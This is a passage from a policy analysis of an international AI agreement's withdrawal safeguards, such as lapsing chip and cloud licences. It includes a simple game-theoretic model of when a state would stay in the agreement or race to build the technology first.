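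This is probably the most practical safeguard for a country that imports its chips and rents its computing, because cloud companies can already close an account. Some of these countries might see it as disguised American protectionism, a complaint that Ansari reports about controls on computing generally. MIRI's offer to share the benefits and costs would partly address that complaint. A seat on the body that sets the rules would do more, but the draft at first reserves those seats for the United States and China.

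The two powers would supply most of the benefits, so they would lose much less by leaving.

### Whether states would join on these terms

Every safeguard that makes leaving harder gives a cautious government a reason not to join. Finke warns that members with too little freedom to leave may break the agreement instead. But the African Court's record suggests that governments will readily leave when doing so has few consequences for them.

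Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of the choice. They give the agreement a value of 1 to each side, and count both losing the race and a catastrophe as 0. A state then prefers to stay as long as

V × (1 − c) × w < 1

where *V* is the value of winning the race, *c* is the chance that racing ends in catastrophe, and *w* is the state's chance of winning if it leaves first. With their example values of *V* = 1.5 and *c* = 0.1, a state should stay unless its chance of winning is above 74%. If winning is worth 2, the threshold falls to 56%.

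In this model, safeguards deter withdrawal by reducing *w*, a leaving state's chance of winning. If lapsed licences cut *w* from 80% to 50%, the value of leaving falls from 1.08 to about 0.68, and the state stays.

The same calculation shows who would need persuading to join. A leader that thinks it has an 80% chance of winning a race that starts today would value the race at 1.08, slightly more than the agreement, so it would stay out however generous the exit terms were. It would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%. Its rival, with a 20% chance, values the race at 0.27 and should join eagerly, even with locks on its chips.

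The model's numbers are invented, and a real government would not treat defeat and catastrophe as equally bad. But the model suggests that strict exit terms would deter the leading country most, because it would benefit most from being able to leave. It would probably accept them only if it feared the technology itself or doubted that its lead would last.
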